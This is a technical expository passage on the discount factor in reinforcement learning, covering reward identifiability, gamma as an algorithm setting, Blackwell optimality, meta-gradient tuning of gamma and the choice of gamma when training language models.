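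- If the two functions already differ in how much weight they take away in the first step, this happens in almost every environment. The only requirement is that the agent's actions can affect its chance of reaching some state other than the end.

The hyperbolic function in the example halves a reward's weight in the first step, so at that step it differs from every exponential function except the one with γ = 0.5. The results also apply to two exponential agents with different discount factors.

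These results show that watching an agent may not be enough to identify its reward and discount factor, but a program can still use other information to choose between the possibilities. For example, a programmer who knows that few people enjoy paying for unused gym memberships can rule out the reward in the second row, but that knowledge did not come from watching this agent.

Skalse and Abate assume that the task is episodic, meaning that it ends within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, to keep hyperbolic sums finite. Some of their supporting results also cover tasks that are certain to end eventually but have no fixed limit on their length, such as tossing a coin until it lands heads. They do not give an exact description of the ambiguity for resolute agents.

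Changing the delay helps here too. If the benefit of exercise arrives on the same day, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = 14 under the true reward but −1 under either false one, so an observer who sees the agent start to exercise can reject both false rewards. The observer could also offer the sophisticated agent a guarantee that it will exercise, which the agent would pay for under the true reward but not under the reward in the third row.

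A discount function with more parameters requires more such comparisons. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies quasi-hyperbolic agents and finds that a researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions to determine both β and δ. One comparison is not enough. Suppose an agent will give up a certain reward for 9.03 now if the reward is two steps away, and for 9.50 if it is one step away. The ratio of these amounts gives δ = 0.95, but β cancels out because it reduces both by the same proportion. If the agent wants 20 to give up the same reward when it is immediate, then βδ = 9.5/20 = 0.475, so β is 0.5.

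## When is the discount factor only a setting of the learning algorithm?

The discount factor in a program's code may not describe what its designers want. Someone who trains a program to play Tetris usually wants it to clear as many lines as possible, whether early or late in the game. That goal corresponds to γ = 1, but the program may learn to clear more lines when trained with a γ of about 0.85.

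*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two roles of the discount factor. The evaluation discount factor (here γ_e) defines a policy's score, and the guidance discount factor (here γ) is a setting of the program that looks for a good policy.

### Less noise, more bias

Lowering γ reduces the noise in the discounted sum of rewards. If every reward includes independent noise with variance σ², the sum has a variance of σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 5σ² for γ = 0.9. Lowering γ also limits the error from a faulty model. A program that overestimates every reward by 0.1 overestimates the total by 10 if γ = 0.99 and by 1 if γ = 0.9.

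Lowering the discount factor γ introduces a bias that more data cannot correct. A reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.61 with γ = 0.99 and 0.005 with γ = 0.9, so a program that uses γ = 0.9 almost ignores consequences that take that long to arrive.

In the Tetris example, *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) applied the Bellman equation repeatedly to improve estimates of the values of positions. Tetris has too many positions to store a value for each, so the program approximated the values from a few features of the board. With γ = 1 it removed about 4,000 lines per game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88 it removed slightly more than 20,000, averaged over ten training runs and 100 games for each. The score counted all lines equally, whatever the value of γ.

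Petrik and Scherrer limit the loss from using γ instead of γ_e by adding two terms:

R(γ_e − γ)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ_e)] + 2Rγε/(1 − γ)³.

R is the largest reward and ε measures the error of each approximation. Lowering γ increases the first term, the bias, and reduces the second. If γ_e = 0.9, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at γ ≈ 0.77, where it is about 69. At γ = 0.9 it is 180, although no policy can lose more than 100 in such a task. Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that bounds like this are too loose to explain the whole improvement.

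Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A row has ten squares and each piece fills four, so clearing a row takes 2.5 pieces on average, while approximation errors can occur at every piece. A lower γ therefore removes more error than reward. But in their illustration with γ_e = 0.99, lowering γ helps by this argument only if the errors are very large, at least 40 percent of the value of receiving a reward of 1 on every step.

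### Too many policies for the data

Jiang and colleagues study a program that estimates transition probabilities from data and then finds the best policy for the estimated model. They compare planning with a high γ to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits noise in the data. They base the comparison on the number of policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities when the rewards are fixed. When γ = 0, the only such policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties).

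Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. The proof compares the original world with a slower one, where on each step the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. An agent with γ = 0.9 in the slower world ranks policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 does in the original, so the same policy is best for both. If some state offers less than the highest reward, a γ close enough to 1 puts at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies in the set, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. Having more candidate policies increases the chance that a bad one looks best in a small data set.

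The experiments used 1,000 random tasks of this size, with γ_e = 0.99. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets for each task and each amount of data, which ranged from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. The loss was typically a U-shaped function of γ. The γ with the lowest loss averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

These values are low partly because every action in the tasks led at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice soon faded. In a maze, a γ of 0.5 would give little weight to any exit more than a few steps away. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

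A program can choose γ from the data by cross-validation. It uses part of the data to find a policy for each candidate γ, then scores the policies with γ_e in a model estimated from the rest. In the 2015 experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. However, a small validation set can favour short-sighted policies.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the planning horizon from state to state, making it shorter where the learned model is less accurate. Pitis's state-dependent discount factors, by contrast, represent the agent's preferences.

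### A penalty on large values

Statisticians often prevent overfitting with a regularizer, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering γ adds such a penalty in temporal-difference learning. This method moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after each observed transition, by a step proportional to the difference between them. If γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the difference is

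r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s) = (1/1.1)[1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s)].

Without its last term, the bracket is the ordinary update with γ_e = 0.99 and rewards 10 percent larger. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty on V(s)² would. In general, the penalty is (γ_e − γ)/(2γ) times V(s)², so it grows as γ falls.

The penalty applies only when the agent visits a state, so rarely visited states are penalized less. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and tests on 1,000 random four-by-four grids confirmed this. A lower γ also helped less when the agent moved quickly around the whole grid, because even a short run then gave a representative sample. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates worked about as well as a lower γ.

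They also trained programs to control simulated robots, using 20 training runs per setting and at most 200,000 steps of experience. They scored the programs by undiscounted total reward over 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 were best, and with less experience, lower values generally did better. Results varied widely between robots, so the researchers recommend testing several discount factors for each task.

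A low γ can also keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) illustrates this with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. Suppose waiting at the start costs 1 per step, each of the five steps to the goal costs 3, and there are no costs after that. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs 10 and going to the goal costs 12.3, so the agent never leaves. It goes only if γ is above about 0.92. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and waiting forever costs an infinite amount.

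### Does γ belong in a task that never ends?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that γ should not define the goal of a continuing task. The argument concerns programs that cannot represent every policy, as is usual in large tasks.

Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms but cannot tell them apart, so it must take the same action in both. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. Action B gives 0 in the first and 1.05 in the second. With γ = 0.9, always choosing A gives a total discounted reward of 5.26 starting from the first room and 4.74 from the second, while always choosing B gives 4.97 and 5.53. Which action is better therefore depends on where the robot starts. If it could tell the rooms apart, it would choose A in the first and B in the second, which is best from either starting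 room.

To rank the available policies, the designer needs a single score for each. Naik and colleagues propose averaging the values of the states, weighted by the share of time d(s) that the policy spends in each state s in the long run. This removes γ from the ranking. Let J be the weighted average value and r̄ the average reward per step. Averaging both sides of the Bellman equation V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)] gives

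J = r̄ + γ × (average value of the next state).

If the current state is distributed according to d, so is the next one, which means that the average value of the next state is also J. Then J = r̄ + γJ, and

J = r̄/(1 − γ).

Every policy's average reward is divided by the same number, so changing γ does not change the ranking of policies. The same holds for any other discount function of delay whose weights have a finite sum.

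In the factory example from the first section, running the machine hard leaves it broken a third of the time, so the average reward is 14 × 2/3 ≈ 9.33.

| Policy | γ | Value, working machine | Value, broken machine | Weighted average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 96.6 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| Gentle | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 22.4 | 11.2 | 18.7 |

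At γ = 0.5, hard running is worth more from either state, but gentle running has the higher weighted average because each policy has its own weights. Gentle running keeps the machine working, so its average depends only on the working state, which is the more valuable one.

The identity therefore does not let a programmer choose γ freely when using an ordinary learning method. Q-learning, for example, looks for the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, so with γ = 0.5 it would run the machine hard. Naik and colleagues make this point with a repeated choice between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. They agree with the 2018 textbook by Richard Sutton (also their co-author) and Andrew Barto that γ is merely a setting of the algorithm if the program directly maximizes the weighted average.

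A critic can reply that many tasks have a known starting state. If the factory opens with a working machine and its owner wants the highest discounted income from that day on, each policy has a single score. Choosing a policy is then an ordinary optimization problem whose answer depends on γ, even for a program that cannot represent every policy.

Naik and colleagues reject this score because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a long life, spent in states the agent may never revisit. This is a good objection if the designer cares equally about all dates, but a weaker one if early rewards are worth more, for example because the owner can invest them. The paper's title is too strong, because discounting from a fixed start does define an optimization problem, though perhaps not the one the designer of a long-lived system wants to solve.

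### How close to 1 is close enough?

Maximizing the average reward ignores any finite delay. David Blackwell introduced a criterion in 1962 that avoids this drawback. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best from every state for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the highest average reward.

Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. Unless this difference is always zero, it is zero for only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many states and finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so the rankings stop changing beyond some γ below 1. A policy that is best just above this point stays best all the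 way to 1. In the factory, the last change is at γ = 0.8, and gentle running is Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that it is not enough to know when a Blackwell-optimal policy becomes best and stays best. In their example, an agent chooses between three options:

- a reward of 1 at once
- 6 after one step and −8 after two, worth 6γ − 8γ²
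- 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The immediate reward is best for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third option is also worth 1, so a program that solves the task with that γ may return the wrong policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every best policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 in this task.

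They also give a formula for a safe γ that needs only the number of states, the largest reward and a common denominator for all rewards and probabilities. The formula uses a theorem that gives a minimum distance between any two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Since 1 is always a root of the relevant polynomial, the last change of ranking must be at least that distance below 1.

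The bound is extremely conservative. For the factory, the formula gives a γ of about 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, although any value above 0.8 would work. Ordinary computer arithmetic can barely distinguish that number from 1. The bound is still useful in theory, because the number of digits needed to write γ grows only polynomially with the size of the task, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. But methods whose running time grows with 1/(1−γ) would take far too long.

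Later papers have tightened the bound. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) reduces the bound on −log(1−γ), which is roughly the number of nines in a discount factor such as 0.999, by a factor at least proportional to the number of states, n. It also covers two-player games. But the resulting bound on 1/(1−γ) still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

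*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) continues this work and notes that no such bound is possible without an assumption like the common denominator. For example, in a choice between a reward of 1 now and 1 + x one step later, the threshold is 1/(1+x), which can be arbitrarily close to 1 if x can be arbitrarily small.

A learning program has the added difficulty of not knowing the transition probabilities. Naik and colleagues add that most methods for learning discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1. One reason, according to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), is that the best action may be only slightly better than the next best. In the factory with γ = 0.99, gentle running is worth 1,000, and running the machine hard once before returning to gentle running is worth 999.05. To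 choose correctly, the program must estimate these values to within about 0.1 percent. With γ = 0.9, the values are 100 and 99.5, a difference of 0.5 percent.

### Adjusting γ during training

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, a program can start with a low γ and raise it as it learns. Amit and colleagues trace this idea to a 1997 paper by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch. They also report that OpenAI used a similar schedule for OpenAI Five, its program that plays the video game Dota 2.

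*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a program that adjusts γ throughout training. The program updates its policy using the current γ, calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed the updated policy's performance, and moves γ in the direction that would have improved performance. It also adjusts λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the program relies on observed rewards instead of its own estimates of future value. The paper reports significantly better performance on large tasks.

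A program that adjusts its own γ needs a separate measure of performance. If it scored itself using the γ it was adjusting, it could raise its score on positive rewards by raising γ, without acting any better. Someone must therefore still decide how the final score weights delayed rewards.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that most such methods look only one policy update ahead when they adjust γ, though some later versions look several updates ahead and do better. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network learns the whole target towards which the program moves its estimates, rather than just γ and λ, so the target need not be a discounted sum.

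### Training language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of a word) is usually one action. In many reasoning tasks, the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, which means no discounting. The total reward stays finite because responses have a limited length.

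Researchers give two main reasons for setting γ = 1. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) does so because rewards are very sparse. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this choice avoids putting long responses at a disadvantage. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth 0.61 at the first token if it came after 500 tokens, but only 0.37 if it came after 1,000.

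Training still needs a way to reduce noise, and λ can provide one. The learning algorithm PPO usually judges a token by adding up the prediction errors from that token onward, with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. Each error measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the program's estimate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 as common settings, under which an error 50 tokens later has a weight of 0.08. If the program's value estimates are exact, later errors average zero, so λ affects only the noise, while γ changes the total that training maximizes. If the estimates are inaccurate, λ also introduces bias.

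Training with γ = 1 can still favour longer or shorter responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) uses γ = 1 but subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the original model. Longer responses accumulate more of this penalty, so the paper adds a reward for length to compensate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* finds that PPO also influences length, because it averages its loss over all the tokens in a response. When a small reasoning model was trained, the loss fell as responses grew longer. The paper also argues that λ = 1 can favour short responses whether or not they are correct.

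Few papers compare γ = 1 with a lower value. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) trained Gemma 2 with γ = 0.98 and with γ = 1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 88.1 percent with γ = 0.98 and 87.1 percent with γ = 1. On MultiArith, another set, it was 98.8 percent and 98.5 percent, respectively. These differences are too small to establish a benefit without repeated training runs.

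*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a γ below 1 shortened the average response on GSM8K by 22 percent for Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct and by 13 percent for Llama 3 8B-Instruct, with no significant change in accuracy. These figures are averages over several training runs. For each model, the researchers reported the γ that gave the shortest responses among those that matched or exceeded the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. A γ picked in advance might therefore shorten responses less or reduce accuracy.

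Different kinds of reward may also need different values of γ. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each reward its own γ while training models to write out long reasoning. A low γ worked better for a repetition penalty because it directed the penalty at the repeated tokens. The reward for correct answers needed a higher γ so that useful early steps earned enough credit. With a lower γ for correctness, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not seem to lead straight to an answer.
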